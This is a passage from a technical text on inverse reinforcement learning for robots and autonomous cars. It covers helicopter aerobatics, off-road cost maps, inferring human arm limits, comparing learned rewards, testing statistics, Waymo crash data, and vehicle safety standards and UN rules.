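$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + b_t + \text{noise}, \qquad y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + d^k_j + \text{noise} .$$

Here $z_t$ is the intended state and controls at time $t$, $f$ is a rough dynamics model, and $b_t$ corrects that model's errors. The recorded state and controls at step $j$ of flight $k$ are $y^k_j$. The index $\tau^k_j$ gives the matching moment in the intended flight, and $d^k_j$ allows for a slow drift in position. The first equation keeps the result flyable, and the second keeps it close to the recordings.

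The algorithm alternates between estimating the intended flight from the time-aligned demonstrations and using that estimate to improve the alignment. The alignment step uses a technique from speech recognition. The engineers also added some of the pilot's knowledge, for example that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane. They entered these facts as noisy measurements because no helicopter can flip exactly on the spot.

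Aligning the flights also improved the dynamics model. The rough version came from 20 minutes of flying and ignored the air that the helicopter stirs up. In some manoeuvres, its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to three times gravity. These errors recurred at the same points in a manoeuvre, so Abbeel and colleagues fitted a separate model for each moment $t$. They gave data from moment $t'$ a weight of $e^{-(t-t')^2/\sigma^2}$, with $\sigma$ usually between one and two seconds. At $\sigma = 1$, data from half a second away gets 78% of the full weight, and data from two seconds away gets 2%.

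On its first autonomous run through a long aerobatic display, the helicopter had a typical position error of 3.29 m. Adding data from its own flights to the model cut the error to 1.75 m. For rolls on the spot, its position varied by about 2.3 m, compared with 4.6 m under an earlier controller that followed a hand-written trajectory. In a "tic-toc", the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings like an upside-down pendulum. Every hand-written trajectory for this maneuver failed, but the learned one worked on the first attempt. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than the demonstrations.

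A wide range of penalties worked, probably because the inferred trajectory was so close to one the helicopter could fly. Hand-written trajectories often had not been. A good target therefore made the weights much easier to choose, but following one fixed trajectory makes sense only while the original plan remains a good one. Nobody else was flying in the helicopter's display area, but a car that followed a recorded trajectory would have no way to decide what to do when another driver cut in.

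The same group taught the helicopter to land with its engine off. In this manoeuvre, called autorotation, air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow the helicopter just before touchdown. The engineers took the pilot's best demonstration of that last phase and manually edited it to be slower, so that the helicopter would finish with no forward speed. The helicopter landed 25 times without damage. If the landings were independent, a failure rate of up to 11% would be consistent with that record at the 95% level. The computer could control the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch.

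### Putting a price on rough ground

An off-road vehicle can drive through a bush or over a small ditch, but going around may be better. Crusher, an autonomous off-road vehicle, chose its routes using a cost map, which assigns a cost to every patch of ground. Its planner looked for the route with the lowest total cost. Crusher's engineers originally set these costs by hand, which frustrated them, and any change to the perception software could force them to start again.

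Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, learned the costs from experts' routes. This is IRL in the strict sense, since the algorithm looks for costs that make the expert's route the cheapest. It starts with equal costs everywhere and plans a route between the expert's start and finish. It then updates the cost $C$ of terrain with features $F$:

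$$C_{\text{new}}(F) = C_{\text{old}}(F)\, e^{\eta R(F)} .$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $R$ is a regression model trained to be positive for terrain on the planner's route and negative for terrain on the expert's. Because $R$ depends on features, each update also changes the cost of similar terrain elsewhere.

Suppose the planner goes straight through 10 squares of bushes, while the expert drives round them over 14 squares of grass. Every square starts with a cost of 1, and each update multiplies the cost of bushes by $e^{0.1}$ and that of grass by $e^{-0.1}$. After two updates, the route through the bushes costs 12.2 and the expert's costs 11.5, so the planner chooses the expert's route. The full algorithm continues until the expert's route has a lower cost than the alternatives by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from it.

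### Why undriven ground is ambiguous evidence

A driver who crosses a meadow takes only one route, but may have had no objection to driving on the grass on either side. Some earlier systems labelled undriven ground near a route as impassable, so the same grass could be labelled passable under the wheels and impassable two metres away. These systems relied on a classifier to handle the labelling errors.

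Silver and colleagues raise the cost of undriven ground only if the planner would have used it. If the current costs send the vehicle through a thicket that the expert drove around, the cost of something in the thicket is probably too low. They lower the cost of driven ground only until the planner prefers the expert's route, so that route may still include a high-cost ditch that the expert crossed to avoid a long detour.

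Some ambiguity remains. If the thicket contains both saplings and boulders, one detour can't show which the expert was avoiding. The expert may also have known about a bog behind the thicket that the sensors couldn't detect.

Experts' routes are often slightly longer than necessary, which can distort the costs. For example, an expert might curve across 110 squares of uniform grass when a straight line would cross 100. The curve has a higher total cost than the line for any positive cost of grass, but the basic update keeps lowering that cost because the expert's route contains ten more squares of grass. Silver and colleagues therefore divide each route's counts by its total, which makes the two routes' counts equal, so the update leaves the cost of grass unchanged. In one of their illustrations, this method raised the cost of grass by about 12%, and the planner could then reproduce a second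 expert's route that it had previously missed.

They also let the algorithm replace the expert's route with the lowest-cost route inside a narrow corridor around it, which removes small wobbles. In an example where two routes passed slightly too close to some trees, this replacement roughly tripled the learned cost of trees. A corridor that was too wide also removed useful information.

A driver's actions can also differ from the driver's plan. Suppose an expert heads for a gap, discovers a dead end and turns back. In a log that pairs the early part of the drive with everything that followed, the expert seems to have chosen a pointless detour. To find such moments, Silver and colleagues fit a very flexible cost function to each demonstration separately and remove the moments that still fit unusually badly. They suggest that an engineer inspect the removed moments, which may reveal something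 missing from the perception or planning software.

### Crusher in the field

In one test, they learned costs from satellite images of about 60 km² and compared the resulting routes with those of a team member who had not worked on these costs. The mismatch was 23% smaller than with a map that engineers had built by classifying the terrain and choosing a cost for each class. In the tests on overhead data, experts drew their routes on the maps instead of driving them, which helps IRL because the expert and the algorithm then have much the same information.

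Crusher also drove two courses with each kind of map:

| Course and map | Distance | Average speed | Total cost incurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 |
| 1, hand-engineered | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 |
| 2, hand-engineered | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 |

With the learned maps, Crusher took slightly longer routes, drove 4 to 9% faster and incurred 15 to 23% less cost. Two courses are too few to say how large the advantage would be elsewhere. But the learned maps became the default in 2007, and Crusher used them for more than 600 km of driving monitored by the project's sponsor. Engineers still designed the features and the planner, and separate software chose the vehicle's immediate movements.

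Wulfmeier and others later replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network that maps sensor data directly to rewards. Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula (2024), in *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*, a simulation study that adapts the method to boats, give the gradient that trains such a network. Summed over states, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\, \nabla_\theta R_\theta(s),$$

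where $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrations visit state $s$ and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is how often the current model expects to. This is the maximum entropy rule of observed minus expected, with visits in place of features.

Where both numbers are zero, the ground contributes nothing to the gradient. Its reward depends entirely on how the network generalises from other places, so still water might get the same reward as a flat road. A vehicle can reduce this risk by using several networks trained on the same demonstrations and assigning a low reward to ground where they disagree, though this won't help if all the networks make the same mistake.

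### Inferring the limits of a human arm

Finn and colleagues used guided cost learning on a real robot arm, but this method does not infer separate constraints. In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018) inferred a cost function and constraints together for human movement. They aimed to predict how a person will move, and a robot working alongside that person could use the prediction.

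A robot and a person held opposite ends of a jointed object made of three light wooden links, the person by a handle. The robot moved its end and stopped, and the person then moved the handle to bring two of the object's joints back to marked angles. Three people each did this 15 times while motion-capture sensors recorded their arm movements.

The cost was a weighted sum of squared errors in the two angles and squared joint speeds. Menner and colleagues assumed that each movement was optimal for some choice of weights. Any part of an optimal path is itself optimal between its endpoints, so they could fit the weights to part of a movement by fixing its start and end at the recorded values. They used only the first 1.2 seconds, about 60% of each movement, because after that people made small corrections they had not planned.

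To find the limits, they took the most extreme values in the data, such as the furthest recorded shoulder angle, as candidates. They then used the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to calculate how strongly each candidate must have constrained the movement to explain it, and kept those whose total effect exceeded a threshold. In a test on a simulated pendulum whose motor could apply at most 5 newton-metres in either direction, the method found the limit in the one direction where the recording reached it. The recording contained no evidence of the opposite limit because it never reached it.

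In the arm experiment, nearly all the evidence supported limits on the shoulder, and none of the candidate limits on the elbow passed the threshold. Menner and colleagues tested each model on movements left out of the fit. The table gives the average error in joint angle.

| Person | Own model, no limits | Own model, with limits | Other people's models, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96° | 0.78° | 2.39° and 3.23° |
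| 2 | 3.26° | 2.45° | 3.59° and 3.99° |
| 3 | 1.87° | 1.56° | 1.91° and 2.22° |

Adding limits reduced the error by 17 to 25%. This reduction was smaller than the variation between movements, but it occurred for all three people. Each person's model also predicted that person's movements better than the other two models did, so a robot might need to learn a separate model for each co-worker.

The low errors are less impressive than they look because Menner and colleagues fix both the start and the end of the movement, so the model only had to predict the path between them. The weights are also hard to interpret, since those on reaching the target angles were around $10^{-2}$ for one person and $10^{-6}$ for another doing the same task. The inferred limits may reflect habit, as moving a light wooden object probably doesn't take a shoulder to its physical limits. A robot should therefore not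 assume that a person can't move further or faster.

### What differs from road driving

Unlike a car in traffic, a robot arm often has to touch other objects to do its job, so the important limit is on force, which a record of positions may not reveal. If a surface pushes back with 50 newtons for every millimetre a gripper presses into it, two demonstrations that differ by 2 mm in depth differ by 100 newtons, which could be enough to break a dish. Engineers who want to learn a force limit therefore need to record force directly. They could then treat the highest recorded force as a candidate limit, as Menner and colleagues did with angles, but it would be weak evidence of a limit if the task never required pressing harder.

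The demonstrator's body can also differ from the machine's. The helicopter pilot controlled the same helicopter that later flew itself, so the recorded flights reflected what it could do. A person who demonstrates a task by hand has different joints from the robot. The inferred shoulder limits help predict that person's movements, but they are wrong for a robot arm, whose joint limits engineers can look up.

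Demonstrations are usually scarcer too. Motional trained DriveIRL on 182,032 recordings, while the helicopter had about five demonstration flights for each manoeuvre. If an operator stays within a possible limit in all five runs, chance can be ruled out only if an operator not following that limit would break it in at least 45% of runs. With 15 runs, that threshold falls to 18%. Methods for small data sets therefore rely on stronger assumptions, such as that every movement is optimal, or on advice from the expert.

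On the other hand, a failed attempt often does less harm. The team behind the 2006 flights could test a controller, correct its mistakes and try again, and never needed more than three rounds. A crash would have destroyed a model aircraft with nobody aboard. Gammelli and colleagues point out that in factories, engineers design the workspace together with the robot. They can include a way to return parts to their starting positions, so that an arm can repeat a task hundreds of times while people stay out of reach.

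## Testing the learned reward, the limits and the whole machine

A car, unlike a model helicopter, has to pass cheaper and safer tests before anyone tries it in the real world. Testing usually starts with the reward and the limits on a computer and ends on public roads, because each later test costs more and puts more people at risk.

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | A reward that predicts new drivers badly | Errors in situations that no demonstration covers |
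| Weights and deliberately bad trajectories | Wrong signs and absurd trade-offs | Mistakes nobody thought to include |
| Reward distances | Real differences between two rewards | An error that both rewards share |
| Known limits | Unsafe states that the learned limit allows | Limits unlike the ones in the test |
| Open-loop comparison | Plans unlike the human driver's | Errors that build up as the car drives |
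| Closed-loop simulation | Collisions that follow from the planner's own actions | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Test track | Real delays, braking and sensor faults | Most of the variety of real traffic |
| Supervised road driving | Situations nobody had simulated | Failures too rare for the distance driven |

### The reward on its own

The first test is how much probability the learned reward gives to the choices of drivers it was not fitted to. An average over all their choices can hide poor predictions in rare but important situations. Suppose cut-ins make up 1% of the held-out moments. Reward A gives the driver's choice a probability of 0.5 in ordinary following and 0.001 at a cut-in, while reward B gives 0.45 and 0.3. The mean log-probability is −0.76 for A and −0.80 for B, so A scores higher even though it almost never predicts what drivers do at a cut-in. Engineers should therefore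 score rare situations separately.

Even a good score in every category applies only to the kind of driving in the recordings. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that optimising a reward necessarily takes the machine away from the data used to check that reward.

If the reward is linear, the engineer should also check whether a careful driver would accept the trade-offs between features that the weights imply. It helps to refit the reward with each driver left out in turn, because a weight that changes sign when one driver's data is removed is probably an accident of sampling.

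The engineer can then alter some held-out demonstrations, for example by braking a second later or moving the car half a metre over the lane edge, and check that the reward ranks each altered version below the original. The reward also needs to rank the altered versions correctly against each other. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three outcomes, where the user prefers A to B and B to C but the learned reward puts C above B. The machine behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. On a motorway, A might be keeping a comfortable gap, B braking hard and C hitting the car ahead. Nobody would notice the mistake until another car cut in and made the comfortable gap impossible.

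Most researchers have evaluated learned rewards by training a policy on the reward and watching it drive. This isn't enough, for the same reason. The policy may drive well even if the reward has B and C the wrong way round, and it may drive badly because training failed, even if the reward is sound.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing rewards directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because potential shaping and rescaling change the numbers without changing the best policy. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each reward to a standard form that removes shaping:

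$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

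We can check this with the earlier example of a driver who is either far from the car ahead or close to it. Under the original reward, a step that starts far away earns 1 on average, a step that starts close earns 0, and the overall average is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the standard form of the reward for staying far is $1 + 0.9 \times 1 - 1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
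|---|---|---|---|
| Far, stay far | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Far, close up | 1 | −9 | −0.45 |
| Close, open the gap | 0 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Close, stay close | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |

The distance between the two rewards is 0. Without the conversion, their correlation would be −0.71 and their distance 0.92, making them look nearly opposite.

The distance depends on which transitions go into the comparison. As before, suppose the shaped version gives 9 for an attempt to open the gap even if the attempt fails. The distance is still 0 on data where every attempt succeeds, but it rises to 0.91 if the comparison weights successful and failed attempts equally. An engineer who used only recordings from light traffic would miss the fault that makes the car tailgate in heavy traffic.

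Gleave and colleagues also proved a guarantee. If a machine follows the best policy for reward $R_B$ when the true reward is $R_A$, it loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $K$ is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy makes some transition more often than the comparison data does. The bound holds even in a new environment, provided the data cover what happens there. But it is loose. Since $\|R_A\|_2/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the size of a whole trip's reward, the guarantee says little unless the distance is well below $1/(16K)$.

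Drawing states independently also creates impossible transitions, such as a car that jumps across a junction in a tenth of a second. A learned reward can return almost any number for these because its training data contained nothing like them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found that this can distort EPIC distances. They compared two learned rewards for a simulated arm. A policy trained on the first scored 82.3, and one trained on the second scored only 32.8. Yet on data from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the second (0.165 against 0.182). Their alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the dynamics instead, and it gave distances of 0.050 for the first reward and 0.064 for the second.

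DARD relies on the dynamics staying the same, so it can't reveal problems that would arise from moving a reward from a car to a truck. Wulfe and colleagues report that it becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as happens with small time steps and smooth rewards. Driving data at ten samples a second may well have this problem. Skalse and colleagues argue that neither measure bounds the worst-case loss across all pairs of policies. Their own family of measures, STARC, gives upper and lower bounds on that loss, but also depends on the dynamics.

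All these distances compare two rewards, and the driver's true reward is unknown. An engineer can still use them to test the fitting procedure by inventing a reward, simulating a driver who follows it, and measuring how closely the procedure recovers it. The engineer can also fit rewards to different groups of drivers, or by different methods, and see which ones agree. Gleave and colleagues suggest that larger clusters of similar rewards are more likely to be right. That is reasonable, but if every fit used the same features, all the rewards will omit whatever those features leave out.

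### Bounding what the policy could lose

Sometimes an engineer doesn't need to know the true reward, only that the policy does well under every reward that plausibly explains the demonstrations. In 2018, Brown and Niekum published a way to calculate this with Bayesian IRL:

1. Draw many rewards from the probability distribution that the demonstrations support.
2. For each one, calculate how much more the best possible policy would earn than the policy under test.
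3. Sort these losses, and use a high one as a bound.

With 59 independent draws, there is a 95% chance that at least one falls in the worst 5% of the distribution, since $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$. The largest loss among them is therefore a 95% confidence upper bound on the 95th percentile. Bounding the 99th percentile at the same confidence takes 299 draws. The usual sampling algorithms produce correlated draws, so in practice the engineer needs more.

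The choice of percentile matters a great deal when a policy is dangerous under one unlikely reward. In the earlier cut-in example, two prompt responses raised the probability that the driver dislikes short gaps to 95.3%. Braking hard loses nothing if the driver does dislike them and 9 under the other reward, so the 95th percentile of its loss is 0 and the 99th is 9. For easing off, both percentiles are 3. An engineer who looked only at the 95th percentile would choose to brake hard, which could be dangerous with a lorry close behind.

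The calculation inherits the assumptions of Bayesian IRL. If the features leave out the lorry, no draw will include it.

### Two kinds of error in a learned limit

The *false-safe rate* of a learned limit is the share of unsafe states that it allows, and the *false-unsafe rate* is the share of safe states that it forbids. To measure either rate, the engineer must already know the true limit. One way is to simulate operators who keep to a chosen limit, run the learning method on their trajectories and compare the learned limit with the chosen one. For stopping distances, a brake test gives the true value.

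The braking example shows why the false-safe rate matters more. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 28.6 m to stop. If the learned limit is 27 m and the car waits until it is that close to brake, it reaches the queue at 4.7 m/s, or 17 km/h. If the learned limit is 35 m, the car starts braking about a third of a second early and needs to brake at only 5.7 m/s² to stop in time.

Overall accuracy hides the difference. If 1% of states are unsafe, a limit that forbids nothing is 99% accurate but has a false-safe rate of 100%. Even a low false-safe rate can mislead, because a planner favors states with high reward, and the reward may be highest on a shortcut through a small unsafe area that the learned limit allows. The engineer should therefore also run the planner with the learned limit and count how often it violates the true one.

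False-unsafe errors are harmful too. A limit that forbids everything in front of the car leaves the planner with no permitted plan, or makes it brake hard on a clear road.

### From matching recordings to driving

In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a trajectory from each recorded moment, and the engineer measures its distance from the driver's trajectory. Each proposal starts from the recording, so errors don't accumulate from one to the next. If the planner always drives 0.1 m/s too fast, every one-second plan is off by at most 10 cm, which looks excellent. In closed-loop testing, the same error brings the car 6 m closer to the vehicle ahead in a minute, unless the planner reacts to the shrinking gap. *Beyond the Benchmark* found this weakness in its planner with the best open-loop score.

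A planner's closeness to a human driver is a weak guide to safety, even in closed-loop tests. In the 7,051 simulated scenarios in *TreeIRL*, tree search alone averaged 3.82 m from the expert's trajectory and a forecasting model trained by imitation averaged 3.86 m, but the forecasting model collided about five times as often. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained their scorer with and without slight random noise in the data. The distance from the expert was 2.29 on their measure both times, but the overall safety score was 0.925 with noise and 0.850 without. An average over thousands of ordinary moments hardly changes when a planner fails to brake in a few of them.

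When the other cars in a closed-loop simulation replay recorded drives, they move as real drivers did but can't react to the car being tested. In Motional's full-vehicle simulations, adding the safety filter to DriveIRL cut the rate of front collisions from 0.05 to 0.03, but the rate of being hit from behind rose from 0.16 to 0.28. A following driver who could react might have avoided most of those rear collisions, so Motional counted them as a sign of slow driving rather than danger. Some may still point to a real hazard, but we can't tell which from replayed traffic.

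Simulated drivers who react have the opposite weakness. If they always brake in time, a planner can cut in front of them without penalty. It makes sense to test the planner in both kinds of traffic and examine the scenes where the results differ.

Simple simulators also leave out much of the car. Phan-Minh and colleagues moved their simulated car along its planned path without modeling its dynamics. Full-vehicle simulation runs the complete software with realistic physics and can catch faults in how the parts work together. One of Motional's two smoothing programs sometimes took 247 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 15 m/s to travel 3.7 m. Motional's engineers suspect that this delay upset tree search, which plans as if the car has already carried out its last command. While the slow program was still running, the search kept issuing commands for more braking, and the car then received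 a sudden, harsh braking command.

Yet the problem barely showed up in simulation, where tree search had 0.29 sharp brake taps per simulation with the slow program and 0.27 with the fast one. On the road, it had one every 0.60 miles with the slow program and every 1.49 miles with the fast one.

A test track can reveal such delays before the car drives in traffic. Engineers can stage the same cut-in repeatedly with a soft target, then run it in the simulator and check whether the results match. Track testing is too slow to establish that failures are rare, because even thirty runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

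On public roads, a safety driver takes over before a collision, so the collision count should stay at zero no matter how badly the planner drives. Engineers instead count takeovers and simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

### Tuning the cost with scenario tests

Scenario tests can also help to find the reward. Car makers often already have a library of these tests, and an engineer usually adjusts the cost function by hand until the planner passes. Fischer, Werling and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and BMW treat the test results as evidence about the right cost function in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*.

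Each test combines a traffic situation with a number $f(\tau)$ that is positive or zero if the planned trajectory $\tau$ passes. In one, the car starts far too close to the vehicle ahead and has four seconds to get within 5 m of a safe distance. In another, it starts well below its target speed and has to end within 1 m/s of it. Braking hard would pass the first test and fail the second, so the cost function has to balance the two.

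The method gives a test the probability

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(\tau_\theta)}},$$

where $\theta$ contains the cost weights and $\tau_\theta$ is the trajectory they produce. A shortfall of 1 gives 0.27, exact compliance 0.5 and a margin of 5 gives 0.993. Since the curve is nearly flat after that, a large margin on one test can't make up for failing another. The algorithm tries random changes to the weights, tends to keep those that make the results more probable, and gives more importance to whatever the planner is still failing.

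Fischer and colleagues first generated tests from 40 trajectories of a simulated driver whose cost function they knew. Each trajectory gave two tests, one of the final gap and one of the final speed. The starting weights passed 47.5% of the training tests and 55% of the validation tests, and the learned weights passed all of them. They then used six tests from three scenes of real merging traffic in China. The resulting cost function passed all six, and 24 of 30 tests from other scenes. People drive differently, so probably no single set of weights could have passed all 30.

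The method scored perfectly in simulation without recovering the simulated driver's preferences. Relative to the weight on keeping a safe distance, the learned weight on jerk was nearly 50 times its true value. The tests measured only the final gap and speed, so they provided little evidence about comfort. In situations where jerk mattered, this cost function would produce different driving from the simulated driver's.

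Fischer and colleagues describe how the same approach could combine tests with demonstrations, which might supply the missing evidence. They also suggest retuning automatically whenever a change to the planner makes a test fail. That would save a lot of work, but a planner tuned to pass a test may still be unsafe in other situations, so engineers need separate tests that are never used for tuning.

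### How many miles are enough

TreeIRL drove 268 miles without a takeover for the car ahead. If such failures occur at random with an average of $r$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $m$ miles is $e^{-rm}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{268} ,$$

or about one failure every 89 miles. So the test is consistent, at the 95% level, with a planner that needs rescuing from a rear-end collision several times a week.

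People crash far less often than that. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, calculated a human rate for the whole urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use during the study period. The human rate was 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), or one every 246,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that a machine crashes less often, engineers would need

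$$\frac{3}{4.06} \approx 0.74 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single crash. Ten test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would take two years.

A good machine could still fail this test by bad luck. One with a third of the human crash rate would have about a 60% chance of at least one crash in that distance. A test that allows some crashes takes more miles. If it allowed up to six in 2.9 million miles, a machine with 1.28 crashes per million miles would pass about 90% of the time, and one with the human crash rate would pass only 5% of the time. If the machine were just 10% safer than people, reaching the same confidence would take about 200 million miles. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so testing a claim about deaths would take even more miles.

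These figures assume that the machine doesn't change during the test, but few developers could leave their software alone for years, so they need faster evidence. Simulation helps because engineers can skip the uneventful miles. If a dangerous cut-in happened once every 500 miles, 10,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash would represent 5 million miles of driving and limit this kind of crash to about one every 1.7 million miles. That holds only if the simulated cut-ins are as hard as the real ones and the simulated car behaves like the real one.

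Engineers also count leading indicators, frequent events that tend to precede crashes, such as hard braking or a very short time to collision. Measuring the rate of an event a hundred times as common as a crash takes roughly a hundredth of the miles. But a fall in the indicator may not mean an equal fall in crashes. For example, TreeIRL's advantage over DriveIRL was much larger in takeovers than in simulated collisions.

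### Crash records from driverless cars

Once a fleet is large enough, researchers can count its crashes directly. Teoh and colleagues did this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit funded by insurers. They found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The data cover about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, with 64 such crashes.

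The two counts were hard to compare because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the federal regulator, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from several companies. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control, which left 736. They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

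That judgement is subjective, but only a large error in it would reverse the result. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. If the reviewers had missed as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate. Chance alone puts the 68% reduction in a range of roughly 60 to 76%. The human figures include all kinds of vehicle, and the driverless mileage comes from Waymo.

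IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than people's by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on little data. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, which is the most relevant result for car-following. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, so there is no sign that they avoided rear-end crashes by braking in ways that drivers behind them couldn't handle.

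This is much stronger evidence than any simulation, but it concerns a complete service, including the sensors, the maps and the choice of where to operate. It isn't evidence for inverse reinforcement learning, and Teoh and colleagues apply their results only to the vehicles they studied. It is also limited evidence about deaths, because although the federal data contained no fatal crashes for the period, 50 million miles without one is consistent with a fatal crash every 17 million miles.

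### Checks in service and after each change

No set of tests covers everything a car will meet, so the car should also check whether its present situation resembles the data used to derive its reward and limits. The software has to measure how unusual the combination of features is, not just each feature separately. A one-second headway is common in dense traffic, and closing at 5 m/s is common when the next car is far away, but the two together may be almost absent from the recordings. The software can also evaluate the situation with several rewards fitted to the same demonstrations and check whether their results differ.

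The threshold is hard to set. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 means 36 false alarms an hour, so a car that stopped at every alarm would itself be dangerous. A milder response, such as a longer following distance, does less harm when the alarm is false. These checks also can't react to anything the sensors miss.

The unusual moments are worth recording and adding to the training data, but adding them changes the reward and can alter behaviour in unrelated situations. For example, if the engineer scales the braking feature by dividing by its largest value, one recording of very hard braking changes the scale of that feature. A reward distance between the old and new versions gives a quick first indication of how much the reward has changed.

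The engineer should then rerun every scenario and compare the results one by one. If both versions collide in 70 of 7,000 scenarios, the averages are identical, but the new version may have fixed 30 old failures and introduced 30 new ones. The engineer should examine the 30 new failures before the car returns to the road. Miles driven with the old version still provide some evidence about the new one if the change is small, but nobody can say how much without data showing that the two versions drive alike.

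## What standards and regulators ask to see

Before a driverless car or an industrial robot goes into service, its maker usually has to persuade someone outside the engineering team that it is safe enough. None of the main standards or regulations explains how to validate a reward inferred from demonstrations. They apply to the whole machine, so engineers must work out what the requirements mean for its learned parts.

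### Four standards for cars

Car makers mostly work to four documents, which are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity (up to 3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, up to 4) and controllability (how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm, up to 3). A total of 10 gives the strictest safety level, D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A fault that makes a driverless car drive too close to the vehicle ahead could kill someone and could happen on almost any trip, and there is no driver to intervene. It scores 3 + 4 + 3, so it needs level D.

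It would be very hard to develop a neural network to level D of ISO 26262. The standard lets engineers divide a requirement between independent parts, so a conventional safety filter can meet level D while the learned planner needs only quality management. This works only if no fault in the planner can disable the filter.

Suppose an engineer learns a minimum headway of 0.7 seconds from drivers who tailgate. The software works as designed, so ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, doesn't help. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by inadequate design. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as a wet road that lengthens the stopping distance, and then redesign the system or restrict where it operates. They also have to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. For a learned reward, the search should start with situations where the demonstrations don't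 determine the reward, such as a cut-in that no recording contains.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for artificial intelligence. Engineers must specify what the training data should contain, check the data against that specification, and analyse how gaps or errors could lead to unsafe behaviour. For demonstrations, the specification would cover who drove, in what conditions, and which runs the engineers deleted. These requirements are easier to apply to a task like recognising pedestrians, where a person can label the right answer, than to learning a reward, whose right value nobody can label.

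The fourth document, UL 4600, is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address, but it prescribes no particular tests and sets no pass mark.

### The UN rules and national law in late 2026

The safety case is also central to the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026. The forum voted twice on identical requirements because two treaties govern vehicle rules, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 treaty, once one member country approves a car, its maker can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has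 no such arrangement.

Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 treaty, was not yet in force in early December 2026. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them, meaning at least 13 of the 62, objected within six months. It can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Global Technical Regulation 26, the version under the 1998 treaty, is a template with no legal force until a country writes it into its own rules, as *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, explains.

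Both versions require the maker to show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The maker must also have an audited system for managing safety, monitor its cars in service, and report significant safety events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which quotes the draft, notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means the automated driving system. So an authority will read the maker's argument, and may ask for more tests, rather than compare a learned reward with a list of approved weights.

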